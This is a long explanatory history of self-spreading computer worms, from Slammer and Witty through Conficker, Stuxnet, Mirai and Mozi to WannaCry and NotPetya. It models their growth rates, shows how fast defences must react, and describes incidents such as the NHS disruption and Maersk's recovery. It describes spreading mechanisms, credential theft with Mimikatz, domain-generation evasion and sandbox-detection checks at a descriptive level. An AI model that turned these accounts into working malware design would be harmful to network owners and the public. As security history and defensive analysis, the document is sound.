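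The same traffic caused the damage. An infected machine could usually send more traffic than its site's Internet link could carry, so one or two copies might disconnect everyone at the site. The flood of packets to new destinations also crashed routers and switches. Besides the cash-machine failures, Moore and colleagues mention failed data-entry terminals at the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington. None of this required a payload, but Nicholas Weaver said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) that a slightly larger version of the worm could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

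Administrators began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. They were also fortunate that few essential services needed port 1434, the one Slammer used. If the worm had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Filtering relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues conclude that it did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had reached almost every susceptible machine long before the first filter was in place.

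Only prevention could have worked, and the patch had been available for six months. But partial patching would not have been enough to keep Slammer below the epidemic threshold. If people took a day on average to clean an infected machine, K would have to fall below one infection per day. At 4,700 scans per second, that would happen only with about eleven vulnerable machines left on the entire Internet. Each patch still protected the machine that had it, and more patching would have slowed the outbreak.

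### Witty and whether a destructive worm burns itself out

Witty did have a destructive payload. It attacked firewall and monitoring software from the company Internet Security Systems, so its victims were people who had made some effort to protect their computers. The software inspected incoming traffic for signs of attack, and the part that read instant messages contained a buffer overflow that a single packet could exploit, as with Slammer. *Analyzing the Attacker* (Weaver and Ellis, 2004) reports that the company released a fixed version on 9 March, eEye published the vulnerability on 18 March, and somebody released the worm on the evening of 19 March.

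Each copy of Witty sent 20,000 packets to random addresses, then tried to overwrite a block of about 64 kilobytes at a random place on one of the infected computer's disks. It repeated this until somebody restarted the computer or the damage crashed it. Shannon and Moore estimate that the worm infected at most about 12,000 computers, nearly all of them within 45 minutes.

A worm like this can destroy its hosts and still cause an outbreak. A copy can't spread from a machine it has destroyed, so damage to the host limits the worm's spread by adding to c, the rate at which copies disappear. Under the threshold condition, this damage prevents an outbreak only if c exceeds K.

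Witty was far from that point. At the peak of the outbreak, an infected machine sent an average of 970 packets per second. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, this gives K ≈ 0.0027 per second, or about 10 per hour, so each copy took around six minutes to infect another machine. Starting from 110 machines, the equation predicts 90 percent infection after about 42 minutes, which agrees with the timing of the outbreak.

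Witty lost machines much more slowly than it infected them. Half of the infected machines were still active after 12 hours, a loss of about 6 percent per hour. Shannon and Moore think the payload caused most of these losses, and filtering and cleanup caused the rest. Even if the payload caused all of them, Witty reproduced about 170 times as fast as it destroyed its hosts.

A copy of the worm could usually reproduce before the damage it did disabled its host. It had to send about 358,000 packets on average to find one vulnerable machine, which took 18 rounds. After each round it chose one of eight disk numbers to write to, and on a machine with a single disk, most choices matched no disk. According to Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, the worm then went back to sending. Such a machine would typically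 have lost about two small blocks by the time its copy had reproduced, which could be fatal if a block held part of the operating system.

Some infected machines did fail early. Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post for the security company F-Secure, that the estimate of 12,000 infected machines was probably too low, because many corrupted themselves almost at once and hardly showed up in outside monitoring. If so, those machines stopped spreading the worm early, as the argument predicts, but the rest spread it quickly enough to make up for the loss. Weaver and Ellis conclude that the payload caused immediate damage without significantly slowing the worm.

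Witty therefore shows that a destructive worm can infect nearly every machine within its reach before it destroys its hosts and dies out. A worm that wrecked each machine on arrival would fail to spread, but its author can avoid this with a fixed delay. Witty's author had already weighed the benefit of a working host against the damage and set the delay as a number in the code, so the worm did not need to make that choice.

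Researchers disagree about how the outbreak began. CAIDA's telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that the odds of a single copy infecting so many by chance were worse than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷, and concluded that the attacker had started the worm on a prepared set of machines. Weaver and Ellis agreed, and thought the attacker had probably broken into these machines earlier. Kumar and colleagues later traced the release to one machine and concluded that the worm had targeted a US military base.

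Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) offers an explanation that does not require a prepared set. Some of the vulnerable products monitored whole network links, so a packet to any address behind the link could infect them. Errata Security estimates that such systems at the US Defense Department monitored about 10 percent of all Internet addresses. One of the worm's first few random packets would then have hit a military system, and the worm would have spread quickly over the fast links between these systems. This undermines the calculation of the odds, which assumes that each machine can be hit at only one address. It does not by itself explain the evidence from the worm's random numbers. The dispute hardly matters for the speed of the outbreak, since Weaver and Ellis estimate that Witty would have spread worldwide from a single machine in under two hours.

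Witty's author also made a mistake with random numbers. The generator was sound, but the worm combined its output into addresses in a way that left about 10 percent of the Internet's address range unreachable. Kumar and colleagues infer that about a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped infection for this reason. As with Slammer, no copy of the worm could detect the error, and the error did little to limit the outbreak.

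### How fast a defence would have to be

The table compares the three outbreaks. Early in an outbreak, a copy takes a time of 1/K to infect another machine. Cleanup alone could stop the worm only if it removed copies within that time on average.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 | Witty, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
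| Time between patch and outbreak | 23 days | Six months | Ten days |
| Time for a copy to infect another machine | 33 minutes | 12 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Time to infect most vulnerable machines | Under 14 hours | Under 10 minutes | About 45 minutes |

Witty infected the fewest machines but spread much faster than Code Red. Before Slammer, owners of uncommon software could feel fairly safe from scanning worms, because a random scan would rarely find them. But a worm's growth rate, K, depends on the product of its scan rate, s, and the number of vulnerable machines, N, so a high scan rate makes up for a small population. Moore and colleagues warned after Slammer that a similar worm could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour, and Witty confirmed the warning a year later with even fewer machines.

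None of these worms was as fast as it could have been. Before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues studied designs that would shorten the slow early stage and repeat fewer scans. In their simulation, one such worm infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. They also calculated that a worm starting with a complete list of likely targets could infect almost all of them in less than 30 seconds. No outbreak has tested this calculation, which assumes that copies of the worm would not seriously obstruct one another the way Slammer's did.

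*Internet Quarantine* estimated how quickly an automatic defence would have to react. It compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any packet that matches the worm's code. In simulations of a worm like Code Red, with every network taking part, blacklisting held the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines if it reacted within 20 minutes. The growth equation explains this limit, because at the simulated rate of 10 scans per second, a copy needed just under 20 minutes to infect another machine. Content filtering had up to two hours to react, because identifying the worm once was enough to block every copy.

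Faster worms left far less time to respond. At 100 scans per second, blacklisting had to begin within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes to hold the worm to 10 percent. At 1,000 scans per second, even filtering had to begin within about 2 minutes. Slammer was close to this last case, because 4,000 scans per second among 75,000 machines give the same K as about 830 scans per second among the simulation's 360,000.

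These results assume that the defence covers the whole Internet. When only the 100 largest Internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm making 100 scans per second still infected at least 18 percent of those machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted, because it kept spreading over the few unfiltered paths. Filtering by customers was less effective. Even when three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic with a reaction time of two hours, a worm as slow as Code Red could reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines.

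Slammer spread from one machine to tens of thousands too quickly for human defenders to stop it. They would have had to notice the traffic, work out what it was and persuade thousands of other organizations to block it.

Slammer was fast partly because its loop was so simple. It did not wait for a reply, examine the target or choose between methods. Each of these steps would have slowed its spread by taking time on every one of the billions of addresses it tried, nearly all of which were useless. Slammer also needed a vulnerability that a single packet could exploit and tens of thousands of machines that shared it.

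Slammer also spread too fast for attackers to improve it. The first version of Code Red spread so slowly that somebody had time to find its fault and release a better version a week later. Slammer's random number generator was faulty too, but the worm had infected nearly every machine it could reach before anyone could have fixed the generator.

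## How worms changed after release, 2003 to 2016

Slammer's outbreak ended before anyone could improve the worm, but later worms changed, sometimes within days of a new defence. People sent new code to copies already running, wrote choices into a worm in advance, or altered code that somebody else had published. Researchers have also asked whether malicious software could evolve without a designer, as biological viruses do.

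### Conficker and its author

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft patched a serious Windows vulnerability that attackers were already using. Conficker, a worm that exploited it, appeared on 21 November. Its purpose was to build a botnet, a network of infected machines that one operator controls. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. It relies mainly on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm, so it gives the defenders' view.

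Earlier botnets received commands from a few dozen fixed Internet domains, which defenders had learned to shut down. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for updates. Since every copy of a version produced the same list, the author needed to register only one of the names and put new code there. Encryption prevented anyone else who registered a name from taking over the infected machines.

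Conficker's daily list of domain names looked random but followed a fixed rule. Researchers extracted the rule from the worm's code and could calculate the lists in advance. They began registering the names before the worm's author could, and pointed them at their own servers, which counted the infected machines that connected. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) explains that buying 500 names a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily for as long as the worm survived. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, agreed to waive its fees. When the defenders announced themselves as the Conficker Working Group on 12 February 2009, they had registered every name for the next ten days. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009), however, the worm's operators still registered some names first.

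The author released five main versions in less than five months.

| Version | First seen | How copies received updates | What defenders had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 names a day in 5 top-level domains | Microsoft had released a patch |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 names a day in 8 top-level domains | Cut off an outside file that A used to locate addresses |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Could also accept updates without contacting a listed name | Announced the Working Group |
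| C | Around 4 March 2009 | 50,000 names a day from 1 April, and directly from other copies | Blocked the names used by A and B |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Directly from other copies | Blocked C's names |

The timing suggests that the author was watching the defenders, although B++ came only four days after the announcement and may already have been in preparation. Version C is better evidence. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), which calls this version D, reports that the worm now spread its 50,000 names over 110 top-level domains, the endings such as .com or .in. National bodies run most of these, and the defenders had to persuade each one separately. The author had only ever needed one working name, so the long list mainly served to make blocking harder.

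Each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it picked them at random, a name that the defenders missed would reach about 1 percent of the machines that day. To reach half of them in a day, the author would have needed about 69 such names:

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5

With the earlier versions, one missed name could in principle be enough to reach every machine. The change multiplied the defenders' work by 200 but reduced the harm a single mistake could do. Some members of the Working Group thought the list was a decoy and the real threat was that copies could pass updates to one another.

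To install version C, the author still had to reach machines that ran the older versions. Some upgraded on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the defenders failed to register two names through human error, and more machines upgraded, bringing the total to nearly a million. The defenders then persuaded most of the national bodies to cooperate in under three weeks. On 1 April, when the new list came into use, they blocked all of it and nothing happened. A week later the author sent out version E through the direct links between copies. It installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, apparently for a separate criminal group, and was set to delete itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group knew of no later version.

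Conficker adapted quickly, but only where its author could reach it. The blocked copies of A and B kept scanning for victims and calculating each day's list, but they no longer changed. They also outnumbered C. A year after the first release, between five and thirteen million computers had A or B, while C had fallen from over a million addresses to between 300,000 and 400,000. C gave the author better control of the botnet, but the Rendon Group lists no method by which C broke into new machines, and the lack of one probably explains its decline.

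### Stuxnet and choices made in advance

Conficker's author could respond to events, but the makers of Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, wrote most of the important decisions into the program beforehand. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers, but its target was a type of industrial controller, a small computer that controls machinery. According to EmbeddedSW's *An Overview of the Industrial Worm Called StuxNet*, the payload acted only if it found a particular Siemens controller connected to frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) made by either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian.

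The spreading code was much less selective. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that Symantec had counted more than 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Each copy carried a record of the machines it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organizations in Iran. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*, the attack started from only ten computers.

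Stuxnet's payload identified its target with a fixed rule, of the same kind as "if this port answers, send these bytes" but longer. Its makers had detailed knowledge of one plant and reduced it to a list of conditions. If another factory had owned equipment that met those conditions, the worm would have sabotaged that too.

Stuxnet's makers revised the worm between releases. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes a version circulating by November 2007 that spread only through infected project files for Siemens's programming software and attacked the enrichment plant by closing valves. Later versions spread more aggressively and attacked the frequency converters instead. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2010) reports that the worm could receive updates from other copies and from a control server, so its makers could also alter it after release.

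### Mirai and its copied code

Mirai spread in 2016 among Internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. An infected device probed random addresses and tried ten logins on any that responded, drawn from a list of 62 that included many factory settings. If a login worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program run by the operators installed Mirai on the new device. Mirai is a borderline worm because it spread without human help, but an infected device could not infect another without the operators' servers.

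Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, starting on 1 August 2016. Infections initially doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than Code Red's did. Most infected devices scanned at under 250 bytes per second, about 6,000 times slower than Slammer. The number of infected devices was between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn.

In August and September the operators added passwords and made the program delete its own file after starting and shut down rival malware on the same device. On 30 September somebody published the source code on a hacker forum, and other people began to make their own versions. Over the following months, Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 new sets of logins and 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. Some groups attacked each other's servers.

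In late November, some versions began to exploit a flaw in the system that Internet providers use to manage home routers, which raised the number of infected devices to a peak of 600,000. The German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon afterwards. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained.

Most changes achieved much less. One group that quickly added passwords ranked only 19th of the 33 in size, while the largest showed no sign of having changed its code. These rankings are approximate because they come from the traffic of a single American provider. Many later versions were nearly identical to the original. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* found only minor edits in seven versions from 2018. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) classified versions by their settings, such as their password lists and the types of attack they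 supported.

### What natural selection needs

Mirai's versions resembled an evolving population in that they descended from a common ancestor, differed from one another and competed for the same devices. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares the history of malicious software to the way one community of species replaces another, driven by changes in the environment, competition and the response of antivirus software. The comparison describes Mirai's pattern well, but programmers wrote each new version, so the pattern is not evidence that a worm can adapt without them.

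For useful changes to accumulate without anyone choosing them, a worm would have to evolve. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) names three requirements for evolution. Something must make copies of itself (replication), the copies must differ in ways that they pass on (variation), and some of these differences must lead to more copies (differential fitness).

Worms replicate, and they face selection because defenders remove some programs and miss others. *Taking the redpill* (2011), which describes an evolution experiment with ordinary machine code, compares antivirus scanners to the immune systems that parasites have to survive. But worms lack useful variation, because computers normally copy files exactly and an error usually breaks the program. For example, the damaged copy that Shoch and Hupp suspected of crashing machines at Xerox could not start properly.

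Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates random changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program. They say that evolution works best when between 10 and 40 percent of changes are harmless. This matters because a new ability often needs several changes, and most of them may be useless until the last one is in place. Suppose that four changes must come first and that a lineage has to survive each of them. If 30 percent of changes are harmless, the chance of surviving four is

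0.3⁴ ≈ 1 in 120

If only 0.5 percent are harmless, it is

0.005⁴ ≈ 1 in 1.6 billion

And these are the odds of surviving any four random changes, let alone the right ones.

Programs can evolve when researchers design the conditions for it. In 1992 the biologist Thomas Ray introduced Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves with random errors and competed inside a simulated computer. Tierra and its successor Avida use simple instruction sets in which a random change has a good chance of producing another working program. Researchers using Avida have seen complex functions develop from simpler ones within days, but they had set up the environment to reward the simpler functions too. A worm on the Internet rarely gets such rewards, because an incomplete exploit gives it no access to a computer.

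Iliopoulos and colleagues expect speed to make up for some of these disadvantages. In a long-running laboratory experiment, *E. coli* bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. They argue that computer viruses could go through that many generations within weeks. At Slammer's early pace of 12 seconds per generation, 31,500 generations would take four to five days.

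However, this calculation assumes that the worm never runs out of machines. Slammer needed about 16 doublings to grow from one copy to 75,000, and then there was almost nothing left to infect. After that, a new generation can begin only when somebody cleans a machine and leaves it vulnerable, or connects a new one. The pace of evolution then depends on how quickly infected machines are cleaned or replaced, which may take days or months, rather than on how fast the worm can spread.

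### Accidental mutations and deliberate disguise

Random errors have occasionally helped malicious programs. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a damaged copy of CIH, a Windows virus, that could still replicate but that most scanners no longer recognized. The error had changed code the virus did not need. All three conditions held, because the virus copied itself, its descendants inherited the change, and the change helped them survive.

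Word macro viruses provide many more examples. They were written in the simple programming language built into Microsoft Word and travelled inside documents. A fault in Word randomly corrupted their code and created thousands of variants. Many still worked, because the original code made Word skip errors, and a virus could spread as long as the one command that copied it was intact. This fits the theory, since macro viruses tolerated errors, which machine code does not, and produced far more surviving mutants. Sometimes the code of two viruses also merged inside one document.

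Even so, the errors in these cases mostly made a virus harder to recognize, without giving it a new way to spread. They are evidence that natural selection can act on malicious software, but only weak evidence that it can produce anything complicated. These viruses also needed people to run programs or open documents, so the cases tell us even less about worms.

Many malicious programs are written to change their appearance. A polymorphic virus encrypts its code differently in each copy, and a metamorphic virus rewrites its instructions so that they look different but do the same thing. Defenders who search for a known sequence of bytes may miss most copies. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and argue that it does not count as evolution, because each copy behaves exactly as its ancestors did. If defenders learn to recognize that behaviour, they can detect every copy.

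Their claim that such copies never differ in reproductive success is too strong, since a scanner may detect one disguise and miss another. A better reason not to count disguise as evolution is that a successful disguise is usually not inherited. The virus generates a new appearance each time it copies itself, so the descendants of a copy that escapes detection look different from it. The damaged CIH virus, by contrast, did pass on its new appearance. A programmer designed the machinery that varies a polymorphic virus, and selection does not improve that machinery.

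Spafford (1994) examined whether computer viruses qualify as artificial life. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, he found no evolution of new functions, and he thought a virus able to evolve them might have to be larger than the operating system it infected. Iliopoulos and colleagues believe a program could evolve new functions more easily by taking in working pieces of other software, much as bacteria exchange genes, than by changing its code at random. They think many of these additions would at least not harm the program.

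This is a reasonable answer to the problem of fragile code, although borrowing a working function is much easier than putting it to use. Iliopoulos and colleagues offer the idea as a theoretical model and did not build or test such a program. They knew of a few failed attempts at self-evolving malware and no successful ones, and they accept that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms.

### Old worms that never changed

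A worm can last for years without adapting. Conficker's author lost contact with most of its copies in early 2009. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used defenders' records to track later infections in 62 countries. In most of these countries, the number of infected machines kept growing until around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the worm's last update. It then fell slowly, by 37 percent a year in the median country, or by half about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after its release.

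The patch was older than the worm, and Microsoft had offered a removal tool since January 2009, but these only helped people who installed them. Infection peaked higher in countries where more people used vulnerable versions of Windows, and in countries with less developed computer infrastructure and skills. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Asghari and colleagues found that infections did not decline measurably faster in countries with national programmes to help people clean their computers. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author could no longer use it. Asghari and colleagues considered it a mistake to ignore the worm, since an infected machine was probably open to other attacks too.

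Conficker declined slowly. Mozi, a worm that has infected routers and video recorders since 2019, seems to have reached a stable level. Its copies communicate directly with one another and pass on the program themselves, so it needs no central server. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the worm with a harmless program. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with around 17,000 in a study of 2022.

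The median infection lasted about 10 hours and the mean about two days, so the worm must have been making thousands of new infections a day to maintain its numbers. As with Code Red, a device that lost the worm but stayed vulnerable could soon catch it again.

Over ten months, Mohammed and colleagues saw no new version of Mozi and no new instructions to it. The most recent vulnerability it exploited dated from 2022, and several were much older. Mozi is also unlikely to evolve soon. If each infection counts as one generation and lasts two days, it would need more than 170 years to reach the 31,500 generations that the bacteria took.

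Mozi can still grow when its surroundings change. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani Internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. The worm had no new exploit, and most of the attacks from these addresses used an old flaw in Netgear routers. Mohammed and colleagues suspect the growth came from old devices newly connected to the network.

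## WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most destructive worms of 2017, used an exploit that had become public only weeks earlier, whereas Mozi relies on vulnerabilities that are years old. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the exploit for its own use.

### The leaked exploit

The EternalBlue exploit used a bug in an old version of the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. Anyone who could reach that service over a network could run a program on the machine without its user opening or clicking on anything. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) report in *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study, that the NSA kept the exploit secret for five years.

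Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly because someone had warned the company about it. On 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which exploited that flaw, and other NSA tools. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June, so owners of supported versions of Windows had almost two months to install the patch before the first worm. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and issued a patch for it only after WannaCry struck.

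*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes the leak as an unusual natural experiment. Few people can develop an exploit this powerful, but once the NSA's tools were public, attackers soon used them to build two destructive worms. Halstead and Righetti infer from this and other evidence that the exploit is the main technical obstacle to making such a worm.

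### How WannaCry spread

Marcus Hutchins, the British security researcher who stopped the main outbreak, described the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on his MalwareTech blog. WannaCry was active by about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May. Each copy began by trying to contact a particular web domain. If it got no answer, it encrypted the machine's files and began its two searches for new targets.

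The local search and the random Internet search worked well together because many organizations block file sharing from the Internet but allow it between their own computers. A random scan needed to find only one exposed machine, and the local search could then reach the rest. The National Audit Office found that organizations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected, and that the worm also spread over the network that connects NHS sites in England. Hutchins suspected a worm because hospitals across the country reported trouble at the same time, and he thought fraudulent emails to staff were unlikely to cause that.

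### The domain that stopped it

Part of Hutchins's job was to register unused domains that malicious programs contacted, as the Conficker Working Group had done, so that he could track the infected computers. On Friday afternoon he ran WannaCry on a test computer, saw it request an unregistered domain and registered that domain, expecting only to track the outbreak.

Hutchins had stopped WannaCry by registering a domain that the worm contacted. A copy that got an answer from the domain quit without encrypting anything or spreading. By Halstead and Righetti's account, the attack had lasted seven hours by then. Hutchins did not learn what he had done until the evening. An employee misread the code and told him that the registration had triggered the encryption, while another researcher, Darien Huss, reported the opposite. Hutchins then ran the worm once with the domain reachable and once with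 it blocked, and it encrypted his test files only when the domain was blocked.

Many people called the check a kill switch, meaning a way for the worm's creators to halt it if something went wrong. Hutchins thinks it was a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and some sandboxes answer requests for any domain, even an unregistered one. Malware can avoid analysis there by requesting a domain that should not exist and quitting if it gets an answer. The malware Necurs does this with five random names. WannaCry used one fixed name, so registering it made ordinary Internet-connected machines look like sandboxes to the worm. Hutchins's explanation seems more likely because it would be odd to build a kill switch that any stranger could trigger, but the code is consistent with both explanations.

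WannaCry checked for the domain only when a copy started. Copies already running could keep scanning, but the new copies they made would find the domain and quit. This may help explain why the infection counts differ. Steinberg and colleagues give a top speed of 10,000 computers an hour, or at most 70,000 in seven hours. The National Audit Office gives a total of more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries, which may include computers that the worm reached but did not encrypt.

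WannaCry would still encrypt files on any network that blocked the domain, and administrators often block domains that malware contacts. MalwareTech also warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again, so people still needed to install the patch.

### What happened in English hospitals

WannaCry locked staff out of computers at 34 NHS trusts and infected 595 GP practices. At least 46 other trusts suffered disruption although they had few or no infected machines. According to the National Audit Office, some of these had shut down their email and other systems because they had received no central advice in time, and others depended on records or test results from infected trusts.

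Staff at infected hospitals could not open patient records or send test results. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS total, and hospitals disconnected other devices to protect them. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of 19,494 after allowing for the usual follow-up appointments. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent referrals cancelled.

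NHS organizations reported no cases of harm to patients. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because NHS England relied on its usual reporting channels and did not count diverted ambulances or cancelled GP appointments.

Every infected organization had computers with unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched in March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had asked trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April, but nobody checked whether they did. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None passed, and it had no power to make them improve. A minority of the infected machines ran Windows XP, which was harder to deal with because it was built into some scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves.

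*NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the head of the National Audit Office calling WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security would have prevented. The NHS was also lucky that the worm struck on a Friday, shortly before most GP practices closed for the weekend. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, probably because the worm arrived there earlier in the day. Hutchins's registration may have spared many trusts elsewhere.

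### Why WannaCry made little money

WannaCry demanded $300 in bitcoin and doubled the price after three days. Such extortion works only if the criminals can tell who has paid and victims expect to get their files back. Ransomware therefore usually gives each victim a separate payment address. Researchers at Symantec found that WannaCry contained code to do this, but a bug made it fall back on three addresses built into the program.

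Because thousands of victims shared these addresses, a payment did not show which computer it was for. Victims had to send the operators a message and hope somebody would match it to a payment by hand. This was impractical with so many infected machines, and security companies soon warned that paying was unlikely to help.

The three addresses had received about $140,000 by early August 2017, when somebody emptied them. At $300 each, that is fewer than 500 payments, or less than one for every 400 infected computers. The Department of Health told the National Audit Office that no NHS organization had paid.

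The bug was in the payload, so it did not slow the worm at all. WannaCry did great damage while largely failing as extortion.

### How NotPetya entered and moved through networks

NotPetya's attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used. Steinberg and colleagues report that the attackers stole a password from an employee of the small company that made M.E.Doc and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years.

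A 2020 U.S. Department of Justice indictment, the fullest account of the next steps, alleges that the attackers altered M.E.Doc's update files on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June. The altered files collected the official identity numbers of organizations using the software. On 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, the attackers redirected update requests to a server they controlled in France. Computers that requested an update between 12:14 and 3:31 p.m. Moscow time received NotPetya.

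From then on the program could spread by itself to other computers on the same network, and it had two ways to enter them. The first was to steal login details. Windows kept those of recent users in memory, and a French programmer, Benjamin Delpy, had written a tool called Mimikatz to show that an intruder could extract them. NotPetya used this technique to log in to other machines as those users. The second was to use one of two leaked exploits, EternalBlue or EternalRomance.

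Patched machines were infected too, because the patch fixed only the bug and did not stop the worm from logging in with an administrator's credentials. One infected machine could therefore be enough to bring down a well-patched network, if someone with wide access had recently used that machine.

Amit Serper, a security researcher, found on the first day that NotPetya would not run on a computer that already had a file with a certain name. A directory called "sh" had kept out the Morris worm in much the same way. But the file had to be created on each computer, and for many organizations the discovery came too late.

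### Maersk, from infection to recovery

The shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc to file its Ukrainian taxes. Steinberg and colleagues trace the infection to one computer in Odessa. Adam Banks, who was Maersk's head of technology, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that an administrator with control over the company's Windows network had logged on to the M.E.Doc machine the day before the attack to make an inventory. The first credential that NotPetya stole there therefore gave it access to the rest of the network.

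By Banks's account, NotPetya infected 55,000 personal computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, and then had almost nothing left to infect. Growing from one machine to 62,000 takes about 16 doublings, so the number of infected machines doubled every 26 seconds on average. Slammer's numbers doubled only about three times as fast. NotPetya was already inside a network full of machines it could enter, so it did not have to search billions of mostly empty addresses.

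Banks said that Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue. Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) also states that patches "were not an effective protection in this case". But the network had other weaknesses. Some servers were running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and IT executives had warned that the parts of the network were not separated enough. Maersk had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, and Steinberg and colleagues note that security improvements did not count towards the IT executives' pay. Banks guessed that with tighter limits on administrator accounts, the worm would have reached only 400 to 500 machines.

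This qualifies Halstead and Righetti's inference about exploits. One of the worst-hit companies was probably compromised mainly because of a stolen login, even though EternalBlue may have been the hardest part of NotPetya to develop.

Maersk took several hours to work out what had happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. The worm had finished spreading long before staff disconnected the global network, which took about two hours according to the Columbia case study, or six to eight hours as Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

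The attack stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, two of them in Rotterdam according to Fortune (2017). Cranes could not load or unload, lorries queued outside, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers. Customers could not book shipments online. Maersk kept control of its ships, and six of its nine businesses operated normally.

Maersk had backups of most servers, but not of its roughly 150 domain controllers, which determine who may use which systems. The controllers held copies of the same data and could restore one another, so nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One survived in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The office's Internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee took it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. (Banks later placed the surviving machine in Lagos,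 perhaps because the data had passed through Nigeria.)

Maersk began taking bookings from existing customers on 29 June, and its operations were closer to normal in the week of 3 July. Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Full recovery took nearly two months.

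People kept much of the business going without computers. Employees took orders by WhatsApp and private email, and port authorities let containers through for four weeks before Maersk filed the customs papers. Banks said that 95 percent of containers arrived on time. Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18* puts the effect on profit at $250 million to $300 million.

### Why the ransom demand was a cover

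NotPetya imitated an older ransomware program called Petya by encrypting files and demanding $300 in bitcoin. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the demand "a ruse", because the attackers could not have decrypted the files of anyone who paid. Kaspersky, a security company, reached the same conclusion within about a day of the attack. Victims were supposed to send the attackers an identification code, but NotPetya generated the code at random, so it could not help the attackers recover a key.

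WannaCry's victims rarely got their files back either, because its operators had no practical way to tell who had paid, although they could release a victim's key. NotPetya's attackers could not recover a key at all. The rest of their operation also makes little sense as extortion. They had access to a large share of Ukraine's businesses for more than two months, then used it to ask for $300 per computer on the eve of a national holiday.

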